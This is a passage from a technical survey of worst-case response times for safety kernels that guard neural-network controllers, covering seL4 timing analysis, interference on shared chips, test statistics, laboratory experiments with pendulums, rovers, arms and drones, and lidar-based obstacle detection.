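To see how close the bounds were to actual times, the researchers built inputs to drive the hardware along the calculated worst path, then timed it. The table shows the results for system calls, the requests that programs make to seL4. The last two rows come from *Towards Verified Microkernels for Real-Time Mixed-Criticality Systems* (Blackham, 2013), which used the longest of 100,000 runs.

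| Version | Calculated bound | Longest observed time |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, any software | 1,635 µs | 305 µs |
| 2011, messages and scheduling only | 387 µs | 46 µs |
| 2012 changes, second-level cache off | 332 µs | 102 µs |
| 2012 changes, second-level cache on | 436 µs | 81 µs |

For the later version, Trustworthy Systems describes the safe bound as about four times the worst observed time. The group assumes that the true worst case is much closer to the observed time but has no proof. Much of the gap arises because these processors discard old cache data at random when they need room for new data, so a safe model can include only a quarter of the cache.

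The last two rows show that switching on the second-level cache, which is larger and slower than the first, shortened the longest observed call but raised the bound by almost a third. With this cache on, an access to main memory takes 96 cycles instead of 60, and the analysis has to assume many such accesses. A designer who needs the lowest guaranteed time might therefore switch off hardware that usually speeds up the machine.

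Earlier bounds relied on loop limits and path exclusions worked out by hand, and they applied to modified versions of seL4 that nobody had fully re-verified. *High-Assurance Timing Analysis for a High-Assurance Real-Time OS* (Sewell, Kam and Heiser, 2017) addressed both problems by analysing the verified version and using a tool that proves that the binary matches the C code. Facts already proved about the C code, such as which pointers can't overlap, then also apply to the binary. After the researchers added a few assertions to the source code and proved them, the tools found limits for all 69 bounded loops, compared with 48 from the binary alone.

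The tools also excluded impossible paths automatically. For a system that sets up all its objects at the start and forbids most complex operations afterwards, this cut the bound from 1.19 million to 532,000 cycles, which is 1 ms at 532 MHz. For general use, the bound was 6.35 million cycles, or 11.9 ms. It was this high because the verified version lacked many of the preemption points added in 2012. Even this bound applied only to objects of up to 64 KiB, and it treated three long operations as if they already had preemption points. A safety kernel that shared this version with unrestricted software therefore could not have guaranteed a response within 10 ms.

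Sewell and colleagues then made object creation interruptible and verified the change, which took an experienced engineer nine weeks. With this version, a system could create new objects while running and keep a bound of about 1 ms, as long as it didn't delete any.

### Why these bounds no longer apply

In July 2026, Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues reported in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* that the original analysis had become "completely meaningless" and that seL4 had "lost any hard real-time guarantees". The processor manufacturer Arm had stopped publishing how long its instructions take, although it later resumed for its simpler designs. The analysis tool no longer had a maintainer, and seL4 had moved to 64-bit processors and gained a more complex scheduler. In their slides, Sillitoe and colleagues date the loss to about 2017, the year the automated analysis appeared.

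The researchers are now rebuilding the analysis for RISC-V, an open processor architecture, with a tool called Heptane. At first, Heptane's cache analysis never finished on seL4 because it kept recalculating blocks before the results they depended on were ready. After the researchers changed the order in which it processed blocks, the cache analysis took about an hour. The whole analysis now takes about three hours and covers 1.5 million blocks, counting each block once for every context in which it can run.

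The result is a worst case of about 21 million cycles, or 21 ms on a 1 GHz processor. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the calculation uses placeholder values, such as three cycles for every instruction that doesn't use memory and at most ten iterations for every loop. These values could make the estimate too low or too high. In the older version, Sewell and colleagues found loops with limits of up to 8,192 iterations.

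The researchers are replacing the assumed instruction times with times derived from CVA6, a RISC-V processor whose design is public. They simulate each of its calculating units with random inputs and record the longest delay. They then use a model checker, a program that examines every possible behaviour of a design, to try to prove that no input takes longer. If it finds a slower input, they can raise the figure and try again. They expect to finish in the first quarter of 2027. Some loops will still need attention because they run through queues whose length depends on how the designer sets up the system. The analysis covers only a single core that executes instructions in order.

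None of this affects the proof that seL4's code is correct, which now also covers the version with the new scheduler on RISC-V. A company that builds a safety kernel on today's seL4 can cite that proof for the separation between programs, but has no proven response time to cite. The published microsecond figures apply to particular old versions, on particular processors, with some hardware features switched off. Trustworthy Systems' project page, *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4*, describes the present timing results as not yet meaningful. Once the bounds are finished, the group plans to combine them with an analysis of the tasks so that engineers can derive deadlines for a whole system.

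### Interference on a shared chip

Static analysis usually assumes that the code runs without interference from other programs, but many chips run the safety kernel and the untrusted controller at the same time on different cores. These cores share parts of the chip, so one program can slow another without touching its data.

Suppose the safety check keeps 200 blocks of data in a shared cache. If a neural network on another core fills the cache with its own data, the check has to fetch all 200 blocks again. At 100 nanoseconds each, this adds 20 microseconds.

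Competition for main memory can add more delay. Suppose a longer check makes 2,000 memory accesses, which take 0.2 ms when the other cores are idle. If three other cores also use the memory and the four take turns, each access may have to wait for three others, so the same accesses can take 0.8 ms. Some memory controllers reorder requests to raise total throughput, which can make the wait even longer.

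Interrupts take processor time directly. If each arriving network packet triggers a 5-microsecond interrupt, 100,000 packets per second use half of the processor's time, so a check that needs 1 ms takes 2 ms. At 200,000 packets per second, the check never finishes. The response-time equation can include interrupts as a task with the highest priority, but only if something limits how often they occur.

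The override may also have to wait for other traffic on the network to the brake. An Ethernet frame of the usual maximum size occupies a 100 Mbit/s link for about 0.12 ms. If the override passes through five switches and waits behind one such frame at each, it is delayed by about 0.6 ms. The delay has no upper limit unless the network restricts how much the other devices can send or reserves a time slot for the override.

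### Isolating the kernel from the untrusted controller

Partitioning gives each program its own share of a resource. With a partitioned cache, the neural network can't displace the safety check's data. Some processors also let the designer lock chosen code and data into the cache, and Sewell and colleagues chose their processor for this feature. The drawback is a smaller cache for everything else on the chip.

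Bandwidth reservation limits how often each core can use the memory. If each of the three other cores in the example above may make only 500 accesses per millisecond, together they can occupy the memory for 0.15 ms in each millisecond. Even if the check overlaps two of these periods, the other cores delay it by at most 0.3 ms, so its accesses take at most 0.5 ms instead of 0.8 ms.

The same idea works for processor time. The current version of seL4 gives each task a budget and a period. A task with a budget of 0.2 ms and a period of 1 ms can't use more than a fifth of the processor, even if it has the highest priority and is stuck in a loop. Avionics designers have traditionally used fixed time slices instead. Lyons, McLeod and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scheduling-context capabilities* that fixed slices lead to slow responses to interrupts and poor use of the processor. For example,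 if a safety kernel owns the first 2 ms of every 10 ms, a signal that arrives just after its slice ends has to wait 8 ms.

A hypervisor is a program that divides a computer into several virtual ones. In the talk that Corbet reports, Mauerer recommended the hypervisor Jailhouse for safety-critical systems with Linux. Jailhouse partitions the computer using the processor's virtualisation hardware, and its developers focus on keeping it simple. But Mauerer said it couldn't split some of the memory regions through which programs control devices. Clocks were a particular problem, because the untrusted partition might switch off one that the safety-critical partition needs.

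Many chips also contain a trusted execution environment, an area whose memory and devices the main operating system can't reach. *Ringmaster* (Habeeb and Chen, 2026) describes a drone that runs its flight control in such an area, on the same chip as Linux. The flight control needs Linux for the network, but waiting for an answer would be unsafe because an attacker may control Linux. It therefore leaves its requests in a shared queue and continues. If Linux stops serving the network, the flight control keeps the drone stable. The design needs a timer that Linux can't block. It also needs control over the chip's power and clock speed to be separate from Linux, since an attacker could otherwise slow down the whole chip.

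Habeeb and Chen assume that other methods handle competition for the cache and memory, so their design ensures that the flight control gets to run but doesn't by itself bound how long it takes to finish. Their reported measurements include a data rate of almost 1 GiB per second into the protected area and a throughput loss of at most 3%. These are good results for a drone that streams video, but neither is a worst-case response time.

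A separate microcontroller, a small computer on its own chip, removes most of these problems because it shares neither memory nor processor time with the untrusted controller. Many microcontrollers also have no cache, which makes the WCET easier to calculate. According to Mauerer, such devices often come with a safety certificate but can be hard to extend. Some chips contain a similar unit, with its own processor and memory, next to the main processor. An algorithm can still be too slow on separate hardware. The reachability check by Lübke and Schupp ran on a small embedded processor, and its bound was over 32 ms. The microcontroller also needs a connection to receive the network's commands, but it must never wait for them. If no command has arrived by the start of the cycle, it should use the backup controller.

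Programmable logic goes further by turning the check into a circuit. If the circuit takes 50 steps at 100 MHz, it always finishes in 0.5 microseconds, because it has no cache, no interrupts and no other tasks. This suits short calculations with a fixed number of steps, such as the carriage's comparison of distances. Larger checks need more circuitry, and engineers have to verify the circuit as carefully as they would a program.

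### What measured latencies can show

Analysis is hardly possible for an operating system as large as Linux, so engineers who use it in real-time systems rely on measurement. The usual test asks the system to wake a task at set times and records how late it wakes. Corbet gives these maximum latencies from Mauerer's 2017 talk:

| System | PC processor (x86) | Raspberry Pi |
|---|---|---|
| Linux with a real-time kernel | about 50 µs | 150 µs |
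| Xenomai, which can run next to Linux | 10 µs | 50 µs |

Jailhouse reached 15 microseconds "in most settings". All these values are far below 10 ms, so the operating system need not be the slowest part of a kernel's response. But Blackham notes that the most demanding motion-control systems need responses within tens of microseconds, which rules out the slower entries in the table.

The figures for real-time Linux also apply only if the program keeps all its data in main memory and doesn't use the network or a disk during time-critical work. The article doesn't state how busy the computers were, how long the tests ran, or which model of Raspberry Pi was used, although the models differ considerably in speed. A commenter on the article explained that the 15 microseconds came from a single board among many and that what is achievable depends largely on the hardware.

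A test's load and duration matter because rare events cause the longest delays. On an idle computer, the safety check finds its data in the cache and no packets arrive, so even a long test reveals little about response times on a busy machine. A short test under heavy load may miss a maintenance job that runs once a day. A useful report therefore states the hardware, the load, the number of trials and the maximum response time measured.

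Measurement is also a good way to check an analysis. If any run takes longer than the calculated bound, the bound is wrong, perhaps because the processor model omits something. Even a large number of runs below the bound doesn't prove that it is correct.

### How long a test would have to run

Suppose the check meets its deadline in n independent trials without a single miss. If the probability of a miss is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that the test leaves plausible, engineers set this chance to 5%:

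(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true probability were higher than 3/n, at least 95% of such tests would show at least one miss.

Jäger and colleagues observed 81,749 decisions by their delivery robot's kernel, the slowest of which took 4.13 ms. If the decisions are treated as independent trials, the rule gives a probability of up to 3/81,749, or about 1 in 27,000, that a decision takes longer. Since the kernel makes 20 decisions a second, two or three slower decisions per hour would be consistent with the data. The same reasoning applies to timings from laboratory pendulum and motor rigs.

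For a failure rate per hour, the number of hours replaces the number of trials. After t hours without a failure, the 95% upper limit is 3/t per hour. A certification standard may require fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, and some targets are stricter still. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour takes

3/10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

without a failure. One machine would have to run for more than 3,400 years. If it failed once in that time, the requirement would rise to about 47 million hours.

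Engineers can shorten the test by running the check more often than the machine would. A check that takes 0.1 ms and normally runs every 10 ms could run a hundred times as often, which reduces 30 million hours to 300,000, or 34 years. But when the check runs without a break, its data stay in the cache, so the test avoids the cache misses that slow the check down.

The trials are also rarely independent. Ten million checks in one afternoon share the same temperature and software, and much the same load. If a delay occurs only when the memory is nearly full, those checks may provide no more evidence about it than a single trial would.

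A thousand machines in ordinary use would together reach 30 million hours in about three and a half years. Their conditions would be more varied and realistic than in a laboratory, but someone would have to record every missed deadline, including harmless ones. Any software update that could affect the timing would restart the count.

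## Laboratory experiments with kernels guarding learned controllers

A laboratory experiment runs the kernel, the untrusted controller and a real machine together. It can expose problems that proofs and timing analyses leave out, such as a floor that is more slippery than modeled. But it covers only the situations the researchers create, and it usually lasts minutes rather than years.

The most detailed recent example is *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, which is also the source of the small rover's message times in the first section. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built the same design for both an inverted pendulum and the rover.

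### An inverted pendulum on a shared chip

The pendulum is a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pole swings freely at the arm's end. The controller has to keep the pole upright by turning the arm.

Everything runs on one AMD chip with four main processor cores. A hypervisor called CLARE gives three cores to Linux, which runs the neural network, and one core to a small real-time operating system, which runs the kernel and the backup controller. CLARE also partitions the cache and reserves memory bandwidth. Linux can't reach the motor or the sensors directly, so each command takes this route:

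1. The kernel's side reads the angles of the arm and the pole and works out how fast they are changing.
2. It sends these four values to Linux through a mailbox that holds only the latest message.
3. The network calculates a motor command and leaves it in a second mailbox.
4. The kernel checks that the pendulum is still recoverable and that the network's message is fresh.
5. The motor receives the network's command if both checks pass, and otherwise the backup controller's.

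To test whether the pendulum is recoverable, the kernel calculates an instability index

xᵀPx

where x lists the four values, measured from the upright position, and P is a matrix of 16 constants. The states with an index below 1 form an ellipsoid, which is meant to lie inside the recoverable set. Nesti and colleagues chose P by searching for the largest ellipsoid that fits. As an invented example, suppose that a lean of 20 degrees gives an index of 1 when the other three values are zero. A lean of 10 degrees then gives 0.25, because the index grows with the square of the lean. After a takeover, the network regains control only when the index falls below 0.1, which in this example means a lean of less than 6.3 degrees.

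The researchers trained the small network, which has 769 parameters, in simulation. When they gave the real pendulum a strong push, the network drove it towards instability. The kernel switched to the backup controller, which brought the pole back to near upright before the network resumed control.

The researchers also timed each step over 10,000 samples:

| Step | Shortest time | Longest time |
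|---|---|---|
| Read the sensors | 0.789 µs | 2.387 µs |
| Read the network's command | 1.694 µs | 3.179 µs |
| Calculate the instability index | 0.174 µs | 0.382 µs |
| Run the switching logic | 0.113 µs | 3.124 µs |
| Send the state to the network | 1.697 µs | 3.693 µs |
| Full loop through the neural network | 288.579 µs | 3,975.657 µs |

The index takes so little time because it needs only 20 multiplications and a few additions. The longest times for the first five steps add up to less than 13 microseconds. The full loop through the network is far less predictable. Its longest time was almost 14 times its shortest and came within 25 microseconds of the 4,000-microsecond control period.

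A late output from the network reduces performance but need not endanger the pendulum, because the backup controller can take over. However, the reported takeover test used a push rather than a deliberate delay in Linux.

The sample is also short, since 10,000 control cycles last only 40 seconds. By the 3/n rule, the data are consistent with up to three late outputs from the network in every 10,000 cycles, or about one every 13 seconds. They provide equally little evidence about rare delays in the kernel's own steps.

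The kernel takes much longer to react than the few microseconds it spends computing, because it has to wait for scheduled tasks to run. The task that reads the sensors and drives the motor runs every 4 ms, and the monitor runs every 2 ms. If the tasks start together and the pole leaves the ellipsoid just after a reading, the next reading comes 4 ms later, the monitor evaluates it 2 ms after that, and the motor receives the backup command after another 2 ms. The total is about 8 ms, not including the motor's response time. For the 0.3 m rod in the earlier example, the error would grow by about 5% in that time.

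This delay matters because Nesti and colleagues left out the one-step prediction that the Simplex proof requires. Without it, the network's next command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the kernel intervenes. They acknowledge that stability is not guaranteed without the prediction, but they omitted it because time and computing resources were limited and the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set. They never saw the problem in their experiments.

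In simulations that started from many points on the ellipsoid's edge, with the model's parameters varied by 5%, the backup controller recovered the pendulum every time. This is good evidence that the ellipsoid is cautious, but a kernel without prediction may act only once the pendulum is already outside it. The pendulum's safety therefore depends on an unproven margin between the ellipsoid and the true limit.

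### A rover and a simulated attack

The rover must drive along a corridor to a QR code about 20 m away, through two turns and past a few obstacles. Its network receives three laser distance readings from a lidar and outputs a forward speed and a turning rate. The rover uses its camera only to find the QR code. The kernel uses only the lidar because distances estimated from camera images are less accurate.

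The kernel sorts the distances to the nearest obstacles into zones. In the outermost zone it limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, and in the next to 1 m/s. In the innermost zone it stops the rover, and a person has to confirm before the network can drive again. The researchers set these limits by experiment because the wheels slip on the corridor floor. To check the front zones, they commanded the rover to drive straight at a wall at its top speed of about 3 m/s, and the kernel slowed and stopped it in time.

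The side zones have a weaker justification. The corridor is only about two metres wide, so zones large enough for 3 m/s would have caused many needless stops. Nesti and colleagues made them smaller, arguing that the network's output can't exceed 1 m/s. But that limit is a property of the untrusted controller, and the safety argument isn't supposed to rely on that controller.

The simulated attack removed the limit. The researchers sent the rover a multiplier for the neural network's output through the network's side of the computer, which has an internet connection, unlike the kernel's side. With a multiplier of 2, the network could command 2 m/s. The rover swerved from side to side, probably because the network had never driven so fast. The kernel reduced the speed in the curves and near the walls, and the rover reached the QR code without an emergency stop.

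The researchers concede that this may not count as a proper cyberattack. Nobody tried to break out of Linux, overload the shared memory or falsify the lidar data. The experiment shows that the kernel can contain commands that are too fast, but it does little to test the isolation between the two sides.

In another test, the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, and the kernel ordered a stop within one 100 ms cycle. The cycle is this long because the lidar completes only ten scans a second. If a box lands just after a scan, detection may take another 100 ms, so a rover moving at 1 m/s could travel 20 cm before the stop command. The researchers also recorded 3,000 execution times, equivalent to five minutes of operation, for the program that contains the kernel. These times included the wait for the network's output, and the researchers concluded that the program consistently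 met the 100 ms deadline.

### An electric motor with a 150-microsecond cycle

The motor experiment by Wabersich and colleagues needed a much faster kernel, a safety filter that ran every 150 microseconds. The motor turned at 1,000 revolutions per minute, and the filter had to keep the motor's two currents within a safe set by correcting the voltages a controller requested.

To meet this deadline, the researchers used the 127-region offline solution described earlier. On a dSPACE 1007, a computer for testing control software, each evaluation took an average of 14.5 microseconds with s = 1 and 23.7 with s = 0.5. Smaller values of s made the filter intervene earlier and more smoothly, as the theory predicts.

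The reported worst-case execution time is 28.04 microseconds, a theoretical bound that covers all 127 regions, including any that the test never reached. This leaves about 122 microseconds of each cycle for measuring the currents and switching the transistors.

But this argument about the algorithm assumes that the computer always takes the same time for the same operations. Unlike the seL4 analyses, it includes no model of the processor's cache and interrupts. If interference added 0.1 microseconds to each of the 127 region checks, the total would rise to about 41 microseconds, which is over the filter's stated bound but still well within its deadline.

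The experiment tested the filter's timing more thoroughly than its behaviour. The requested voltages came from a prescribed step change, not from a learned controller. According to the theory, the filter can bring the machine back if it leaves the safe set, but the experiment didn't test this recovery because a separate control loop kept the currents inside the set throughout. The evidence for recovery comes from the simulated chain of pendulums.

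### Heavy robots, arms and drones

Heydari Shahna and Mattila (2025), in *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, tested a kernel on a 6,000 kg wheeled robot. Two neural networks, one for each side of the robot, set the speeds of the electric motors that drive its hydraulics. The kernel compares each side's actual speed with the requested speed. If the difference exceeds about 0.02 m/s, a less accurate but more robust backup controller takes over permanently. If the difference also exceeds a wider limit, the robot shuts down.

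The researchers injected a fault 82 seconds into a three-minute run by raising the motor commands by 15%. The kernel switched to the backup controller, which kept the robot within the wider limit, so the shutdown never triggered. The reported switch time is approximately 80.001 seconds, which is before the fault. If this is a misprint for 82.001, the kernel reacted within about one 1 ms sampling interval, but that is a guess, so the figure can't support a claim about response time.

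The test was less demanding than the robot's weight suggests. The wheels on its left side turned at no more than 0.17 m/s around the time of the fault, so they travelled less than 2 mm in 10 ms. At that speed, a 6,000 kg machine has about as much kinetic energy as a 20 kg rover at 3 m/s. The check also doesn't detect impending collisions. If the route planner sends the robot towards a person and the wheels follow the request exactly, the speed error is zero and the kernel does nothing. *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance* (Heydari Shahna, 2025), the doctoral thesis that includes this work, lists the study as an unpublished manuscript.

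Tests on a robot arm give a clearer comparison of control with and without a kernel. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) used a publicly available neural network trained, without any safety rules, to move a seven-jointed Kinova arm to a target. Running alone, the network drove a joint past its limit, and the arm's built-in protection shut it down. With either of two versions of a safety filter, the arm stayed within its limits and avoided a collision. The controller ran at 1 kHz, which leaves 1 ms per cycle. The paper also reports that on a Unitree H1 humanoid robot, the manufacturer's software limited how often the controller could run, because higher rates caused delays. A faster filter would not have removed that limit.

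*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tests a larger set of faults. The untrusted controller is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and written instructions into arm movements. The researchers rotated its commands by 90, 137 or 180 degrees, combined the 90-degree rotation with an actuator that ignored small commands, or pushed the arm's hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. Without a protective stop, the arm left its safe set in 83 of 180 faulty runs. The monitor raised no alarm in any fault-free run. An alarm sets the command to zero and locks the joints with brakes, so the arm abandons its task. These results are evidence about fault detection, but not about how quickly a physical arm comes to rest.

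More complicated checks can take much longer. The drone filter in *FastBridge* (2026) simulates the path that a backup controller would fly and checks it against a three-dimensional map of the surroundings. Over four flights, the average loop took 34.3 ms and the slowest 72.1 ms, far too slow for a 10 ms guarantee. The loop overran its time limit in 7 of 4,092 cycles, or about once every 20 seconds of flight. Commands were typically about 80 ms old when they took effect, and 153 ms old at worst. The drone avoided the obstacles, but its smallest clearance was less than 17 cm, and a drone flying at 2 m/s covers 31 cm in 153 ms.

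*Policy Library CBF* (2026) compares several possible escape manoeuvres in each cycle. On the drone's small onboard computer, this took 31.7 ms on average in one flight and 32.6 ms in another. The drone reached all its targets among 10 and 12 moving obstacles, but the obstacles were virtual and the filter received their exact positions and speeds, which made them easier to avoid than real ones.

Some experiments are demonstrations rather than measurements. In *FAITH* (2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid regained its balance after a light push while avoiding boxes around it. Its learned filter ran at 50 Hz but its lidar scanned at only 10 Hz, so the filter reused each scan for about five cycles. The researchers point out that these tests include no safety statistics and don't measure the effects of lidar noise or delay.

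### A hardware proposal without a prototype

Programmable logic might remove much of the variation in these timings. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes using it to coordinate groups of AI systems, robots and human operators. Software would still interpret the situation and plan, then send the circuit short tokens containing, for example, a topic, sender, time stamp and expiry time. The circuit would release an action only if the required tokens had arrived in time and any necessary human approval was present.

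Suppose two drones may enter a building only together, and each drone's "ready" token expires after 50 ms. If the second token arrives 60 ms after the first, the circuit discards the first and neither drone enters. A separate layer near the actuators would limit thrust or trigger an emergency stop, which is closer to what a safety kernel does.

Borghoff and colleagues state that they have no complete prototype, no performance results, and no results from the design tools that translate a circuit description into hardware. They also list unsolved problems, such as how to change the coordination rules during a mission without losing the guarantees. Their paper explains why fixed timing in hardware would be useful, but it has no measurements to support any particular response time. The Pisa pendulum did use programmable logic on a real machine, but only to read the angle sensors 16,000 times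 a second, while the safety check ran in software.

### Comparing the experiments

The table includes the wheeled delivery robot from the section on backup controllers. The times in the table are not directly comparable because they cover different parts of the control cycle.

| Machine and study | Check | Fault or challenge | Amount of testing | Worst or closest available time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
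| Pendulum, Nesti and colleagues | State inside an ellipsoid | Push | 10,000 timing samples | 0.382 µs for the index, 3.124 µs for the switching logic |
| Rover, Nesti and colleagues | Distance to obstacles | Thrown box, doubled speed command | 3,000 timing samples | Within the 100 ms cycle |
| Electric motor, Wabersich and colleagues | Barrier condition | Step in requested voltage | Several values of s | 28.04 µs, calculated |
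| 6,000 kg robot, Heydari Shahna and Mattila | Speed error | Command raised by 15% | One run with a switch | 1 ms sampling interval |
| Delivery robot, Jäger and colleagues | Recoverable sets of two backups | Faults in the untrusted controller | 81,749 cycles | 4.13 ms |
| Kinova arm, *Safe Execution of RL Policies* | Joint limits and collisions | Network trained without safety rules | With and without the filter | 1 ms control cycle |
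| Arm with injected faults, *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring* | Learned safety function | Six kinds of fault | 180 faulty runs | – |
| Drone, *FastBridge* | Simulated backup path | Obstacles | Four flights, 4,092 cycles | 72.1 ms |
| Drone, *Policy Library CBF* | Several simulated escape paths | Virtual moving obstacles | Two flights | 32.6 ms, average |

The complexity of the check explains much of the difference in speed. The pendulum and motor kernels evaluate short formulas that engineers prepared in advance, which takes microseconds. The drone filters simulate future paths during flight, which takes tens of milliseconds. A designer with a 10 ms limit therefore has good reason to do as much of the calculation as possible offline, although this is harder when the obstacles are not known beforehand.

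Only the motor's time is a calculated bound. Jäger and colleagues found that their system's slowest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average, and they call for a formal timing analysis to investigate the gap. The studies with the best timing evidence tend to have the least varied faults. The pendulum study has thousands of timing samples, but the only disturbance it reports is a push. The 180 arm runs with faults test detection more thoroughly but provide no comparable response time.

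### What small rigs leave untested

One successful demonstration of a rare event is weak evidence of a kernel's reliability. If a kernel stops a rover in front of one thrown box, the reasoning behind the 3/n rule gives (1 − p) = 0.05, so the failure probability p could still be as high as 95%. Ten successes in ten independent trials lower this limit to 26%, and 180 in 180 lower it to 1.7%. A rig is well suited to such repetition because a researcher can set a fallen pendulum upright within seconds, at almost no cost. Thousands of automated trials, each with a different push, delay or false command, would be more informative than a single demonstration.

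The tests on the pendulum, the rover, the motor and the heavy robot disturbed the machine, its surroundings or its commands, but left the kernel's own sensor, clock and power supply working. A more demanding test of the pendulum would freeze an angle reading while the pole keeps falling, or fill the shared memory with traffic from Linux while timing the monitor. With the sensor frozen, the kernel might calculate an index of 0.2 in under a microsecond and approve the network's command even though the pole was already beyond recovery.

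The two Pisa networks were small enough to run on ordinary processor cores, so the experiments also leave larger networks untested. Nesti and colleagues note that more complex visual tasks need larger networks and special hardware to run fast enough, and that such hardware can make delays much more variable. The kernel's calculation would stay the same, but the larger network would put more load on the shared memory and might cause more frequent takeovers.

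Laboratory experiments also miss slow changes. Brakes wear, connectors loosen and processors slow down when they overheat. If a rover's brakes lost a fifth of their force over a year, its braking distance from 3 m/s would grow by a quarter, but the kernel would still use the zones its designers measured on the first day. A 40-second timing run or a five-minute drive can't reveal such a fault, however many samples it contains.

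## Kernels that must first perceive the hazard

The kernel on the electric motor reads two currents and compares them with limits that engineers calculated in advance. A current sensor gives a single number with a known maximum error, but no sensor reports that a pedestrian is 12 m ahead. A camera produces pixels, and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can produce more than 100,000 points per scan. Before a kernel can apply a braking rule, a program must turn this data into the distance to an obstacle. This step, called perception, can be slow or uncertain, and in most self-driving cars it depends on neural networks that nobody can fully verify.

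*Savvy* (Shoker, Yasmin and Esteves-Verissimo, 2024) gives an extreme example from a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona. The test car's sensors detected a pedestrian about 6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and took 4.7 seconds to decide that the car had to brake. A kernel that waited for that decision would have acted late, however fast its own check was.

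### Waiting for the next scan

A kernel that relies on lidar can't react to an obstacle before the next scan. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) timed such a kernel for cars. Its obstacle detection took 7.3 ms on average and 38.4 ms at most. Deciding whether to brake took 0.4 ms on average and 9.8 ms at most. These times exclude any wait for new data.

The rover's lidar in the previous section completed ten scans a second. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) collected only two a second in simulations of a later design. The table combines both rates with the longest computing times from *Perception Simplex*.

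| Part | 10 scans per second | 2 scans per second |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next scan | 100 ms | 500 ms |
| Detect the obstacle | 38.4 ms | 38.4 ms |
| Decide whether to brake | 9.8 ms | 9.8 ms |
| Total before the brake command | 148.2 ms | 548.2 ms |

The decision itself takes under 10 ms, but a car at 15 m/s travels 2.2 m or 8.2 m before the kernel sends the brake command.

### A lidar algorithm with a provable range

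A kernel can do its own perception if the task is simple enough. To avoid a collision, it must detect which parts of the road are occupied, but it doesn't have to distinguish a car from a cyclist. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore analyses Depth Clustering, an existing lidar algorithm that uses geometry instead of a neural network. On one core of a small onboard computer, the algorithm processes a scan of 169,600 points in about 40 ms.

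The lidar has a stack of lasers at different angles, so each scan consists of vertical columns of points. The algorithm works through each column from the bottom up:

1. It assumes that the lowest point is on the ground.
2. It calculates the slope of the line between each point and the one below it.
3. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair of points to the next, it marks the upper point as part of an obstacle, along with every point above it.

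When two lasers hit the vertical back of a parked van, the slope is 0 degrees on the flat ground and 90 degrees between the two points on the van. From the last ground point to the first point on the van, the slope is some angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees. The slope therefore changes by θ and then by 90° − θ. At least one of these changes is 45 degrees or more, so the algorithm can't mistake the van for ground.

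The obstacle must be tall enough for two lasers to hit it. (One can be enough if the change in slope is large.) As an invented example, suppose neighbouring lasers are 0.3 degrees apart. Their beams are about 10 cm apart vertically at a distance of 20 m, and 31 cm apart at 60 m. Two beams always hit an obstacle that is twice as tall as this gap, so the algorithm is certain to detect obstacles of 21 cm at 20 m and 63 cm at 60 m. The general rule is a straight line. The algorithm detects every obstacle whose height y at distance x satisfies

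y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. In the example, k is about 0.01 and b is zero. Bansal and colleagues extended the analysis to sloping ground, leaning obstacles, obstacles with a gap beneath them and small errors in the measured distances.

They also tested the algorithm on recorded data from Waymo's cars, using 16 clear-weather scenes with 98,224 labelled obstacles. Of these, 7,565 posed a risk of collision and were far enough away for the main lidar to cover. The algorithm detected 7,402 of them under the test's automatic criteria. The researchers examined the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had not missed any obstacles. They attributed 153 of the cases to inaccurate labels, and in the other ten the algorithm had split a single vehicle into two parts.

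This result supports the proof, but it is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves and the same vehicle can appear in many successive scans. Even if all 7,565 cases were independent, the 3/n rule would allow a miss rate of up to about one in 2,500.

The proof also leaves several hazards uncovered:

- An obstacle below the line, such as a low piece of debris far ahead, may go undetected.
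- Fog, smoke, rain and very reflective, dark or transparent surfaces can prevent a laser pulse from returning. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth.
- An obstacle must be wide enough for a laser to hit it, which means about 17 cm at 75 m for the Waymo lidar.
- At least one laser must hit the ground in front of the obstacle. The main Waymo lidar can't meet this condition within 6.7 m of the sensor, so other sensors have to cover that area.
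- The proof covers the separation of obstacles from ground. It doesn't cover the later steps that filter out noise and draw boundaries around obstacles, and a faulty filter could discard a real one.

### The speed limit in Perception Simplex

Perception Simplex uses this algorithm to supervise a learned driving system. Like the original Simplex design, it has a simple fallback, which is to brake. After each update, the kernel compares the obstacles it detects with the learned system's list, and brakes if the list is missing one that the car could hit.

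The guarantee holds only if the car is slow enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain, minus a safety margin. The highest safe speed follows from the same formula as for the cart whose sensor had a range of only 1 m. For a simulated car that had to detect the 0.75 m high back of a saloon car, Bansal and colleagues calculated a limit of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. They used a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 10 ms, which implies that the car has about 21 m to stop. But their measurements show that computing alone can take 48 ms. The table gives the limit recalculated for longer delays.

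| What the delay includes | Delay | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Value assumed in *Perception Simplex* | 10 ms | 17.7 m/s |
| Longest measured computing time | 48 ms | 17.4 m/s |
| Computing and a wait at 10 scans per second | 148 ms | 16.7 m/s |
| Computing and a wait at 2 scans per second | 548 ms | 14.1 m/s |

The published limit is therefore slightly too high for a lidar that scans ten times a second and much too high for one that scans twice a second. A real brake would lower the correct limit further.

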